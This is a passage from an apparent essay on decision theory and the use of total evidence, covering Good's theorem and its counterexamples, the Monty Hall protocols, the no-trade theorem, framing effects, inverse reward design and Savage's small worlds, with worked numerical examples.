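The doctor's credence of 0.3 was exact. People with little to go on may have only a range of credences, and Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such people can be willing to pay to stay ignorant. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and you may bet on heads, winning 100 or losing 90. The bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 90 = 5, so you intend to take it. You have hardly any idea whether a stranger plays chess, so your credence that they do ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows both facts offers to tell you whether "the coin landed heads" and "the stranger plays chess" have the same truth value.

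If they match, heads is exactly as likely as the stranger's playing chess, and if they don't, it is exactly as likely as his not playing. Either way, your credence in heads will spread from 0.5 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. One common rule is to judge a bet by its lowest expected value over the range. By that rule, the bet on heads will be worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 90 = −71, so you will turn it down and get nothing. Since you can foresee this, you would pay up to 5 not to hear what your friend says. The result depends on the rule as well as the credences, and Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that some other rules for imprecise credences may preserve a weaker form of Good's theorem.

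### The unmarked clock and the lottery

Ahmed and Salow's own counterexamples don't rely on predictors or imprecise credences. The first concerns what people learn when they look at something. Line 3 of Good's proof requires a list of possible results, exactly one of which will occur. The probabilities of these results depend on the protocol, which is the process that determines what information the person gets. A glance at a clock may not provide such a list.

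Their clock has no markings and one hand, which points in one of 60 directions numbered from 0 to 59. If it points to 53, you can learn from a glance only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. You can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each of which costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, you think each has a 50% chance of winning, so you should buy neither. If you look when the hand is at 53, two of the three possible positions are even. You now think "even" has a 67% chance, so you buy it and lose. You would also buy the losing bet at every other position. You know all this beforehand, so you should not look.

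One objection is that someone who saw "52 to 54" could work out that the hand must be at 53. Ahmed and Salow answer that you don't know exactly what evidence your glance has given you, because a hand at 52 would have given you slightly different evidence that you couldn't distinguish from what you have. Some philosophers deny that this can happen. Another objection is that a glance makes the middle position seem the most likely, and with a credence of 0.8 in the middle you would buy the right bet. Ahmed and Salow show that, for suitably priced bets, the problem remains as long as your credence in each of the two neighbouring positions is above 0.25. They claim that Good's theorem depends on how perception works, but they don't claim to have settled how it works.

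Their second counterexample is a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which will be drawn. The prizes are in millions of dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but prefer D to C, a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose they can find out before choosing whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, A is the same gamble as C, and B the same as D, so they can't still prefer both A to B and D to C. If it isn't, their choice makes no difference. So in at least one of the two choices, the only effect looking can have is to make them willing to take the option they now reject. Expected utility theory forbids these preferences, so people who follow it don't have this problem, but some decision theorists consider the preferences reasonable.

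Ahmed and Salow recommend the weaker principle that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. For example, you might program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another, without ever learning which. You can't lose by this, since you could also program it to place the same bet in either case. Similarly, someone who prefers D to C can still choose D whatever the ticket is. Learning the answer before you decide is different, because your credences will have changed and you might not follow the plan.

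### Evidence one has and evidence one could get

Carnap's requirement was about evidence a person already has, whereas Good's theorem applies most naturally to gathering more. Good was aware of this difference and suggested thinking of existing evidence as a record, so that consulting it is itself an observation that takes almost no effort.

This fits a doctor who noted an allergy in the file last year and has forgotten it. Suppose her credence that the patient is allergic is 5%. On the earlier figures, treating is then worth 72.5, which is still more than the 70 from not treating. If she opens the file first, there is a 5% chance that she will find an allergy and not treat. Otherwise she will treat. The expected value is 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 77 = 76.65, so opening the file is worth about 4 units.

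Good's theorem fits less well if the doctor remembers the allergy perfectly, because she has no observation left to make. Schurz attributes a more direct argument to Carl Hempel and to Suppes. If you are certain of something, the probability axioms require your credence in any claim to equal your credence in that claim given what you are certain of. A doctor who is certain of the allergy and who treats because the table recommends it is not acting on her own credences. Schurz thinks this argument is not enough for real people, who estimate probabilities by recalling a few relevant facts and could easily have recalled more. They need a reason to make the effort to recall more, and Good's theorem gives them one.

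Most exceptions to Good's theorem apply only to getting evidence. Once you have the evidence, you do best by your present credences to use it. A reader who already knows who the villain is can't bring back the suspense by ignoring the fact. If you have read the note about the boxes, you should take the box it names, even though you would have been wiser not to read the note. People who favour updateless choice disagree, because they would follow whatever plan seemed best before the evidence came in.

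Suppes doubted that anyone could list their total evidence. If Jones is a personal friend, what we know about him "may be beyond imagining", and people estimate probabilities well enough to catch a ball without listing anything. But evidence can influence a judgement without being listed. The requirement rules out a judgement that would have been different if the person had taken into account a relevant fact they knew.

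### The cost of further thought

Searching and thinking both take time and effort. Good used the term type II rationality for maximising expected utility with the time and effort of thinking taken into account, and type I rationality for maximising it without taking them into account. By the type II standard, a doctor can be right to stop before she has recalled everything she knows about a patient, let alone found out everything she could.

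A person can search for too long even when information is free. Skyrms imagines that there is always something more to learn for free and that the decision can always wait. Someone who always waits to learn more never acts. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing later, so it does not cover this case, even though it seems to justify each delay. Skyrms concludes that we have to evaluate a whole strategy of deliberation, including any chance that it never ends.

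Working out whether further thought is worthwhile also takes thought, which threatens a regress. Often a rough upper limit on the value of further investigation is enough. If the doctor could find out for certain whether the patient was ill, she would treat the ill and leave the healthy alone, which is worth 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = 91. Before any testing, no investigation of that question can therefore be worth more than 91 − 77 = 14. After a negative result on the free test, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3.6. If a second test would cost the equivalent of 5, she can rule it out without knowing how accurate it is.

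This limit covers only whether the patient is ill. Opening the file is valuable because of the allergy, which isn't in the table, so she could be wrong to leave the file closed even if she is right to order no more tests.

### Evidence that one may not use

Anti-discrimination laws often forbid employers to use facts that they must use under Carnap's requirement. Schurz considers a woodworking factory that needs someone strong. Men are stronger than women on average, so an applicant's sex is evidence of how well they would do the job. An employer who uses this evidence will turn away some women who are stronger than the men he hires.

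Schurz's solution is to gather more evidence. If the factory tests each applicant's strength, and sex bears on the work only through strength, then sex adds nothing once the employer knows the test result:

P(qualified | strength and sex) = P(qualified | strength)

Statisticians say that strength "screens off" sex. For sex to become irrelevant in practice, the employer must measure everything that directly affects the work, and measure it accurately. The second condition is demanding. Suppose that 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants are strong enough, and that the test passes 90% of applicants who are strong enough and 20% of those who aren't. A man who passes is strong enough with probability 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87, and a woman who passes with probability 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66, so sex is still relevant after the test. If applicants must also pass a second, equally accurate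 test with independent errors, the figures rise to 0.97 and 0.90. More testing narrows the gap, as Schurz would hope, but it costs money and never quite closes it.

Schurz accepts that when employers lack direct information, they have to trade the expected quality of the person they hire against fairness to individuals. He doesn't think choosing at random would help, because if we measure unfairness by how often a less competent applicant is chosen over a more competent one, a random choice will usually be less fair as well as less effective.

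One can also change the utilities. Schurz says this about affirmative action, where an employer values hiring from an underrepresented group for its own sake, so group membership matters directly and Good's theorem still applies. A ban on discrimination can work similarly. The employer may have whatever credences the statistics support, but hiring on the basis of sex is now forbidden or carries a penalty. If he accepts the ban but suspects that applicants' names would sway him anyway, he has a good reason to ask someone to remove them before he reads the applications.

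## What can be learned from the way a problem is put

A decision maker's total evidence includes the way the problem is stated, because whoever stated it might have put it differently if the facts had been different. The diner who changed his order on hearing about the snails used this kind of evidence. How much anyone can learn this way depends on the protocol for choosing what to say, which problem statements rarely describe.

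### Three hosts

The standard example is the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of the American game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show you a goat and asks whether you want to switch to door 2.

In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant advised switching doors. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reported her estimate that 10,000 people had written to her, most of them to disagree. Nearly 1,000 of the critics signed themselves as PhDs. The critics usually argued that two doors remained, with no reason to favor either, so each must have a probability of 1/2 of hiding the prize.

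Whether that is right depends on how the host decides what to do. The table compares three hosts. The middle columns give the probability, for each position of the car, that the host would open door 3, show a goat and offer the switch. (A host with two doors available picks one at random.)

| The host's protocol | Car behind 1 | Car behind 2 | Car behind 3 | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
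| Always shows a goat behind another door and offers the switch | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Opens one of the other two doors at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Offers the switch only if your first choice was right | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car is equally likely to start behind each door, so the probability that switching wins is the figure for door 2 divided by the total for the row. With the first host, that is 1 / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3. Whichever of the three hosts you face, you see a goat behind door 3 and get an offer to switch.

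The most common explanation for switching is that your door still has its original probability of 1/3, so door 2 must have the other 2/3. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis object to shortcuts like this because they give wrong answers if the host behaves slightly differently. With the random host, for example, this one would wrongly give 2/3. Fallis and Lewis recommend asking how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, which is the method used in the table.

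Even if the host always shows a goat, his habits can affect the odds that switching wins. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, give a formula for any protocol. If the doors start out equally likely, the probability that switching to door 2 wins is p₂₃ / (p₁₃ + p₂₃), where p₁₃ is the probability that the host opens door 3 if the car is behind door 1, and p₂₃ is the probability that he opens it if the car is behind door 2. If he opens door 3 whenever he can do so without revealing the car, both probabilities are 1, and switching wins only half the time when he opens that door. He opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3.

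Hall played the game with Tierney at his dining table. Under the first protocol, Tierney won four cars in ten rounds by sticking and eight in ten by switching. Hall then reread the column and noticed that it did not require him to offer a switch. He won the next eight rounds by opening Tierney's door at once whenever it hid a goat and letting him switch only when it hid the car.

The statistician Persi Diaconis told Tierney that, strictly speaking, nobody can answer the question without knowing the host's motivation. Fallis and Lewis don't think the gap is serious, because readers of a puzzle can assume that what it describes happens every time. Vos Savant's answer is correct under that assumption, but the assumption is less convincing for someone in a real studio. *Don't Switch! Why Mathematicians' Answer to the Monty Hall Problem is Wrong* argues that the usual assumptions are unrealistic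 for a game show, and Mueser and Granberg, who watched a dozen recordings, confirm that Hall offered the switch only some of the time.

A real contestant can still reason about the protocol, since she can have credences about it. Suppose she thinks she has either the first host or the third, and her credence in the third before the game is t. The probability that the car is behind door 1 and the host does what she has seen is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 with either host. The probability that the car is behind door 2 and the host does this is (1 − t) × 1/3. She should therefore switch if t is below 1/2. She can be quite suspicious and still switch, because the third host makes an offer in only a third of his games, so an offer is some evidence that she has the first.

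Few people think about the protocol when they first meet the problem. Mueser and Granberg gave questionnaires to 328 students, each of whom saw one of three basic versions. The share who switched was 19% when the host announced beforehand that he would show a goat, 11% when his rule was unstated, and 18% when he opened any of the three doors at random. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. About 80% of the students gave the probability as 1/2.

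Participants did better on later questions, which mentioned what the host wanted. In the version with no stated rule, 30% switched if the host hoped they would win and 11% if he hoped they would lose. His wishes made little difference in the other two versions, which was correct because the rule already fixed what he would do.

### When the bare content is enough

*Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (Bar-Hillel and Falk, 1982) discusses puzzles in which you learn that at least one of a pair has some property and have to say how likely it is that both do. In a typical one, your new neighbour has two children, and at least one is a boy. If you learned this by asking whether she had any boys, the probability of two boys is 1/3, because the three remaining combinations (boy and boy, boy and girl, girl and boy) are equally likely. If you learned it by running into one of the children,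 and were equally likely to meet either, the probability is (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2, because you were certain to meet a boy if both are boys but had only an even chance if one is.

Bar-Hillel and Falk conclude that a model of such a problem must represent both the information and how it came to light. Nathan objected in 1986 that they were applying mathematics to questions too ambiguous for it, and that one should first make sure a problem has a unique formal solution. Bar-Hillel replied in *Discussion* that real problems seldom come in such a convenient form. I think the reply is fair, since a doctor can't refuse to treat a patient because the case is ambiguous.

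Still, nobody wants to model the motives behind every piece of information. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain when one can safely ignore them and condition on the bare content of a message. The requirement is that every state compatible with the message was equally likely to produce it:

P(message | w) = P(message | w′) for all states w and w′ compatible with the message

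To see why this works, consider the credence one should have in w after receiving the message:

P(w | received message) = P(w) P(message | w) / Σ P(w′) P(message | w′)

The sum runs over the states compatible with the message. If P(message | w) is the same for all of them, it cancels, leaving P(w) divided by the total prior credence in those states. Conditioning on the content alone gives the same result. Statisticians call the requirement that P(message | w) be equal across the compatible states "coarsening at random".

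*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) illustrates how conditioning only on the content of a message can give the wrong probabilities. A friend rolls a die out of your sight and says either "it's 1, 2, 3 or 4" or "it's 3, 4, 5 or 6". If you hear the first, conditioning on its content gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. But if your friend tosses a coin to decide what to say after a 3 or a 4, those numbers lead to this message only half the time, while a 1 or a 2 always does. The correct probabilities are then 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4.

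No other way of choosing the message would meet the requirement for both messages. A roll of 1 always produces the first message, so the requirement holds for that message only if a roll of 3 always produces it too. Similarly, a roll of 5 always produces the second message, so a roll of 3 would always have to produce the second message, but it can't always produce both. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the requirement is guaranteed to hold, whatever the probabilities, only if the possible messages don't overlap. The doctor's test meets this condition, provided the laboratory reports every result, because no result is both positive and negative. The Monty Hall problem doesn't, because "there's a goat behind door 2" and "there's a goat behind door 3" are both true if the car is behind door 1.

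Selective reporting is a practical case of the same difficulty. Suppose the doctor's credence that a new drug works is 0.5, and that a trial comes out well with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.3 if it doesn't. A sales representative shows her a trial that came out well. If the company ran only one trial and would have shown her any result, her credence should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. Suppose instead that the company ran five trials and the representative would show her a good one if there was one. The probability that at least one came out well is nearly 1 if the drug works and 0.83 if it doesn't, so her credence should rise only to about 0.55, even though she has seen the same trial.

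A decision maker can avoid some of this trouble by choosing the question herself. Grünwald and Halpern describe a process in which a sensor is chosen independently of the facts and then reports whatever it detects. Conditioning on the content of the report is then safe, even if the reports of different sensors overlap. Similarly, if a contestant asks whether there is a goat behind door 3 and the host has to answer truthfully, a "yes" leaves the other two doors equally likely to hide the car.

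### Messages nobody expected

Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, restates a more radical position that he first took in 1985. He holds that conditioning on a piece of information is legitimate only if a protocol singled it out beforehand as something one might learn. Suppose someone will make three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order. There are 8 possible sequences of answers and 256 sets of sequences, each of which is an event in probability theory. But at most 15 of these events could ever be exactly what she has learned so far (one at the start, then two, four and eight after successive observations). A rule for conditioning on any of the 256 is therefore too broad.

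Bayesians commonly answer that people should condition on everything they have learned, including the fact that they learned it. Shafer responds that this presupposes a model of everything they might have learned and when. Often nobody can supply such a model, he argues, and this becomes obvious once someone asks for it. He concludes that we also need ways to weigh unanticipated evidence.

Grünwald and Halpern discuss a case in which someone receives a message she could hardly have listed in advance. Judy Benjamin is lost in a region with two Blue areas and two Red ones, and thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Headquarters then tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company's area.

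One proposal is that she should adopt the credences that fit the message and differ least from her old ones, as measured by relative entropy. This raises her credence in Blue from 0.5 to about 0.53. But her credence would also have gone up if headquarters had given any other uneven odds. That violates Skyrms's condition M for learning, since credences that can go up but never down can't average to her present 0.5. In Grove and Halpern's larger 1997 model, which includes what headquarters might have said, her credence in Blue stays at 0.5.

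Shafer is right that Judy can't write down a full protocol, but a rough comparison is often enough. She can ask whether headquarters was more likely to send this message if she is in Blue territory than if she is in Red. If she has no reason to think so, she should not change her credence that she is in Blue territory.

### Being offered a bet

An offer also conveys information, usually from someone with an interest in how you respond. Mueser and Granberg recall a father's advice to a gambler in *Guys and Dolls*. If a stranger offers to bet that the jack of spades will jump out of a sealed deck and squirt cider in your ear, you should not take the bet, because you will end up with an ear full of cider.

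*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) works out how far this reasoning goes. The following example uses its figures. The harvest will be good or bad, and a crop survey has produced one of five findings. Ann and Ben agree on the probabilities below, but each has learned only part of what the survey found.

| Finding | Good harvest | Bad harvest | What Ann learns | What Ben learns |
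|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

In one example, Ben pays Ann $1 if the harvest is good and she pays him $1 if it is bad. Suppose Ann learns that the finding is 1 or 2. Her credence in a good harvest is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, so she expects to gain about 11 cents from the bet. Ben then accepts it. If the finding were 1, he would know it, would think a good harvest 80% likely, and would refuse. The finding must therefore be 2, and Ann's credence in a good harvest should fall to 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which gives her an expected loss of 50 cents.

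So Ann should refuse when she learns "1 or 2", and she will obviously refuse when she learns "5". Ben can work this out. If he learns "4 or 5" and Ann is willing to bet, the finding must be 4, which is bad for him, so he should refuse as well. The only finding on which both might still bet is 3. If they ignored each other's willingness to bet, each would think the chance of winning was 2/3. Once they take it into account, each can see that the chance is 1/2, and anyone even slightly averse to risk will decline.

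Milgrom and Stokey's theorem generalises this. It assumes that nobody prefers risk, that people agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be in each state, and that before the evidence arrives no trade could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. It also assumes common knowledge that everyone accepts the proposed trade: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, new private information can't give people a reason to trade. They will at most be indifferent to trading, and if they all dislike risk they will not trade at all.

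For the proof, suppose that in some circumstances it would be common knowledge that everyone found a trade acceptable and that at least one person strictly preferred it. Before the evidence arrived, they could have agreed to make this trade in just those circumstances and otherwise do nothing. None of them would have expected to lose by this agreement, and at least one would have expected to gain. But the theorem assumes that no such improvement was available at that stage.

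*Learning and Belief Based Trade* explains that a simpler no-trade result assumes everyone has the same prior and responds optimally to everyone else's strategy. Milgrom and Stokey assume less, since their traders can start with different credences about the harvest, provided they agree on what the survey's findings would indicate.

People do trade, often sensibly. A farmer may sell her crop in advance because she can't afford a bad year, and the buyer doesn't need to suspect that she knows something he doesn't. If an insurer offers the same policy to a whole street, the offer isn't evidence about your roof. The theorem is most useful as advice to look for a reason the other person would want the deal even if they knew no more than you do.

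Milgrom and Stokey also prove a result about markets that bears on when people may ignore what they know. If people trade before and after the evidence arrives, then under similar conditions a trader who has seen how relative prices changed would have the same credences whether or not she had read her own private report.

An offer may also be an attempt to mislead. In one round with Tierney, Hall offered him $3,000 not to switch, then raised the offer in steps to $5,000. Tierney switched anyway and got a goat. Hall explained that he knew the car was behind Tierney's first door and kept raising the offer to convince him that it was behind the other one. To interpret such an offer, one has to consider what the person making it expects one to infer.

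Mueser and Granberg's students partly took the host's motives into account. When he offered them $100 to switch, they rated switching as more likely to win if he wanted them to win, and less likely if he wanted them to lose. Many also switched just for the $100.

### Equivalent descriptions

A speaker often has to choose between logically equivalent descriptions. Mince that is 75% lean is also 25% fat, but people rate it more highly when it is labelled "75% lean". Similarly, people find a medical treatment more attractive when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, an example Sher and McKenzie use to introduce the subject in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Psychologists call these framing effects and have usually considered them irrational because the facts are the same under both descriptions.

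In an earlier paper, *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie argued that choosing differently under two logically equivalent descriptions is irrational only if the descriptions are also "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which description the speaker uses. This is close to Grünwald and Halpern's requirement, applied to wording. If speakers are equally likely to say "75% lean" whatever the other facts about the mince, a listener can ignore the choice of words.

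*Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* (2009), a thesis on how readers make such inferences, summarises their experiments with a glass of water, which found that listeners can infer how much the glass used to hold from how someone describes it now. "Half empty" suggests that it used to be full. Suppose, for example, that 70% of speakers say "half empty" if the glass was full before, 40% say it if the glass was empty, and the rest say "half full". A listener who began with a credence of 0.5 that the glass had been full should raise it to 0.64 on hearing "half empty" and lower it to 0.33 on hearing "half full".

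The thesis also mentions evidence that negative quantifiers have a similar effect. "Not many people came to the party", for example, suggests that the speaker expected more.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this explanation to the mince. "75% lean" implies that mince is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" implies that it usually has less fat. A shopper who doesn't know what is usual therefore has some reason to prefer the packet labelled "75% lean". Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, considers whether this information is part of the words' meaning or whether listeners infer it from how the words are used, but the shopper may use it in either case.

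Experimenters generally decide at random who sees which description, so the wording contains no information about the mince. But participants who don't know this are in the same position as a contestant who doesn't know the host's protocol, and may reasonably assume that somebody chose the words for a reason. A difference between the two groups is therefore not enough to show that anyone reasoned badly.

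It doesn't show that they reasoned well, either. Leong (2017) describes two rival explanations. One is that "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat". The other is that "lean" makes people think of the mince's good points first, and they then think of more of them overall. Researchers could test these against the information account by telling people how much fat mince usually contains, or that a coin toss decided the label. If people were only drawing a sensible inference, the effect should then disappear.

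Some framing effects are hard to excuse on any account. The best known comes from a problem Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the choice is between saving 200 people for certain and a 1/3 chance of saving all 600, and 72% of participants chose the certain option. In the other, the choice is between 400 people dying for certain and a 1/3 chance that nobody dies, and only 22% chose the certain option. Some participants may have read the wording as a recommendation, or read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". But someone who agrees that the two versions describe the same outcomes, and still chooses differently, can't justify the difference by any information in the wording. The same is true of a shopper who sees both labels and would still pay more for the "lean" packet.

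A doctor who wants a patient to decide on the numbers alone can give both the survival rate and the death rate for each treatment. The patient then has very little to infer from the doctor's choice of words.

### Stated goals

People who state a goal also choose from several things they could have said, and they tend to choose with particular circumstances in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat this formally for artificial agents. A designer has a true reward function, which represents how much she values each outcome, but she can only write down a proxy for it. The agent's task is to infer the true function from the proxy and the environment for which she wrote it:

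P(true | proxy, environment) ∝ P(proxy | true, environment) × P(true)

The important assumption, which concerns the first factor on the right, is that designers are likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by the true function in the training environment. The proxy may be a poor guide in other environments.

Suppose a designer rewards a gardening robot for reaching the shed and penalises it for distance, but doesn't mention flower beds. The robot's credence that she cares about flowers is 0.5. If the training yard had no flower beds, the reward would have worked equally well there whether or not she cared, so the robot's credence should stay at 0.5. But suppose there was a flower bed in front of the shed, and that she would have left out a penalty for crossing it with probability 0.9 if she didn't care and 0.1 if she did. The robot's credence should then fall to 0.1.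 If crossing a flower bed in a new yard saves 1 unit but loses the designer 5 if she cares, the robot should go round it in the first case, where the expected loss is 2.5 (0.5 × 5), and cross it in the second, where the expected loss is 0.5 (0.1 × 5).

The designer had no reason to mention flower beds because the yard had none. McCarthy's customer, by contrast, could have said when he ordered the cage that his bird was a penguin.

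Later work has changed how agents get this evidence and what they may infer from it. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the agent asks the designer to choose between candidate proxies, and selects the questions that should reveal most about the true function. This method did better in new environments than inferring her aims from a single proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that, given the true function, the proxy is independent of the environment. That assumption would suit a designer who wrote her instructions before seeing any yard. The lack of a penalty for flower beds would then be equally good evidence that she was indifferent to them, whatever the yard contained.

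## When a simplified problem gives the same answer as the full one

Every decision table leaves something out, and often this does no harm. For example, the doctor's treatment table omits the patient's surname, and adding it wouldn't change her choice. Leonard Savage, whose table layout she is using, tried to work out what distinguishes a harmless omission from one like the allergy.

### The sixth egg

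In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage introduces decision tables with the example of an omelette. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have offered to finish making it. A sixth egg may be rotten.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
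| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

If you don't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage splits each column in two, one for each possibility. If you also want to plan what to do when the omelette is ruined, he replaces "break it into the bowl" with more detailed acts, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong".

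Both repairs make the table bigger, and one could repeat them forever. At the limit, a person would make a single decision in her life, by choosing a complete plan for every situation she might meet. Savage calls the problem that includes every relevant distinction the "grand world" and a simplified version of it a "small world".

Savage sums up the two attitudes with proverbs: "Look before you leap" for planning everything in advance, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for leaving things until they arise. He thinks there is some truth in both. Planning one's whole life in detail would be "utterly ridiculous", because people can't even plan a picnic or a game of chess that way. But people who leave things until they arise still have to pick out a problem small enough to plan in full. He says that he can't give rules for picking these small worlds and that it may be a matter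 of judgement and experience.

Savage also calls the "look before you leap" principle "preposterous if carried to extremes". He was rejecting the attempt to plan for everything, and he still built his theory on the principle because he thought people could follow it in small worlds. Some later writers misread the remark as a claim that it would be preposterous to apply his theory outside small worlds.

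### Averaging over what is left out

Suppose that 10% of patients are allergic to the doctor's drug, whether or not they are ill, and that whoever drew up the treatment table knew this. Adding the allergy gives a table with four states.

| | Ill, allergic (0.03) | Ill, not allergic (0.27) | Healthy, allergic (0.07) | Healthy, not allergic (0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −20 | 80 | −10 | 90 |
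| Do not treat | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The original table's values for treating a patient, 70 if ill and 80 if healthy, are weighted averages of the figures above: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−20) = 70, and 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80. In the larger table, treating is worth 0.03 × (−20) + 0.27 × 80 + 0.07 × (−10) + 0.63 × 90 = 77, and not treating is worth 70. The original table gave the same results, so leaving out the allergy did not change the answer.

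This works for any table. Let S be a state in the simplified problem, d a further detail, and u(a, S, d) the utility of act a when both hold. (We will assume that the act doesn't affect S or d.) The simplified table is correct if the value in each cell is

V(a, S) = Σ_d P(d | S) u(a, S, d)

Multiplying both sides by P(S) and summing over the states shows why. Since P(S) × P(d | S) is the probability that S and d both hold, the right-hand side becomes the expected utility of a in the larger problem. Leaving out a detail therefore doesn't change an act's expected utility if each cell contains the average over that detail, weighted by the decision maker's own present credences.

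If the doctor's present credence in an allergy is c, treating is worth 87 − 100c. The original table's value of 77 is right when c is 0.1, which is the correct credence if she knows only the general rate. If she learns that this patient is allergic, treating is worth −13. If she learns that the patient isn't, treating is worth 87, so the table's value is too low but she should still treat. She should treat whenever c is below 0.17. A simplified problem can therefore lead to the right act even when its values are wrong.

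The averaging condition also explains why she could use the table after the diagnostic test but can't use it after reading about the allergy. The test changed her credence in illness, so she changed the probabilities at the heads of the columns and kept the values in the cells. She could keep them because the test result is no evidence about allergies once one knows whether the patient is ill. In symbols, P(d | S, e) = P(d | S), where e is the new evidence. Suppose instead she learns that allergies run in the patient's family, which raises c to 0.3. Her credence in illness hasn't changed, but treating is now worth only 57, and she should not treat.

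Gallow (2024), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes a stricter condition from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis called a set of states "rich" if adding a hypothesis about how outcomes depend on one's acts never changes the value of an act in a state. The allergy affects how the outcome depends on what the doctor does, so the states "ill" and "healthy" are not rich. If they were, she could learn more about what the drug would do without revising any cell of her table. Her averages make the table correct for now, but she may have to recalculate them when she learns more.

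Even a correctly averaged table can leave out a good option, such as opening the patient's file and treating unless it mentions an allergy. An act in the original table can depend only on whether the patient is ill, so the table can't include "treat unless allergic." The doctor can safely use the table to choose between treating and not treating, but not to decide whether to open the file.

### Jones and the convertible

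So far, we have treated the utilities in the larger table as final. Savage doubted that anyone ever reaches a final level. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible, each for $1,000, or keep his money. The value of each choice depends on later events, even though all three look like certain outcomes. The convertible is more fragile, and is worth having only if Jones manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm and scenic. He would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money, and he would be glad to have bought one if prices rose sharply.

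"Owning the convertible" is therefore a gamble on what happens next. In Savage's formal account, a small-world state is a set of grand-world states. "The egg is good", for example, covers every way the world could be if the egg is good. A small-world outcome is a grand-world act, which leads to different experiences in different grand-world states. *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (Drechsler, 2012) illustrates this with Glenn Shafer's version of the omelette problem, in which a guest can taste whether the eggs are less than 36 hours old. "Six-egg omelette" is then a gamble between a superb omelette and an ordinary one.

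Savage calls a small world a microcosm if it satisfies his axioms and meets two further requirements:

- The utility of each small-world outcome equals its expected utility in the grand world.
- The probability of each small-world event equals its probability in the grand world.

Savage infers probabilities from a person's preferences among bets. For example, if getting nothing is worth 0 to you, and a ticket that pays a prize when it rains is worth half as much to you as the prize, then your credence in rain is 1/2. He proved that any small world that satisfies his axioms meets the requirement on utilities, but such a world can still fail the requirement on probabilities, in which case he calls it a pseudo-microcosm.

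### Three probabilities for one event

Suppose Jones's credence that he will get his holiday is 0.5. The convertible is worth 100 to him if he does and 20 if he doesn't, so it is worth 60 on average. A ticket that wins the convertible if he gets the holiday and nothing otherwise is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, which is 5/6 of the value of the convertible. By Savage's method, we would conclude that his credence in the holiday is 5/6.

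We get a different answer if the prize is a season ticket to a theatre near his home, worth 20 to him if he goes away and 60 if he doesn't. The ticket's average value is 40, and a bet that wins it if he gets the holiday is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, so his credence appears to be 10/40 = 1/4. Only a prize he values equally in either case gives the correct figure of 1/2.

For an event B, the probability that Savage's method gives is

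Q(B) = P(B) × E(gain | B) / E(gain)

where P(B) is the grand-world probability and the gain is the difference in value between winning the prize and not winning it. Q(B) equals P(B) only if winning is worth as much given B as it is on average.

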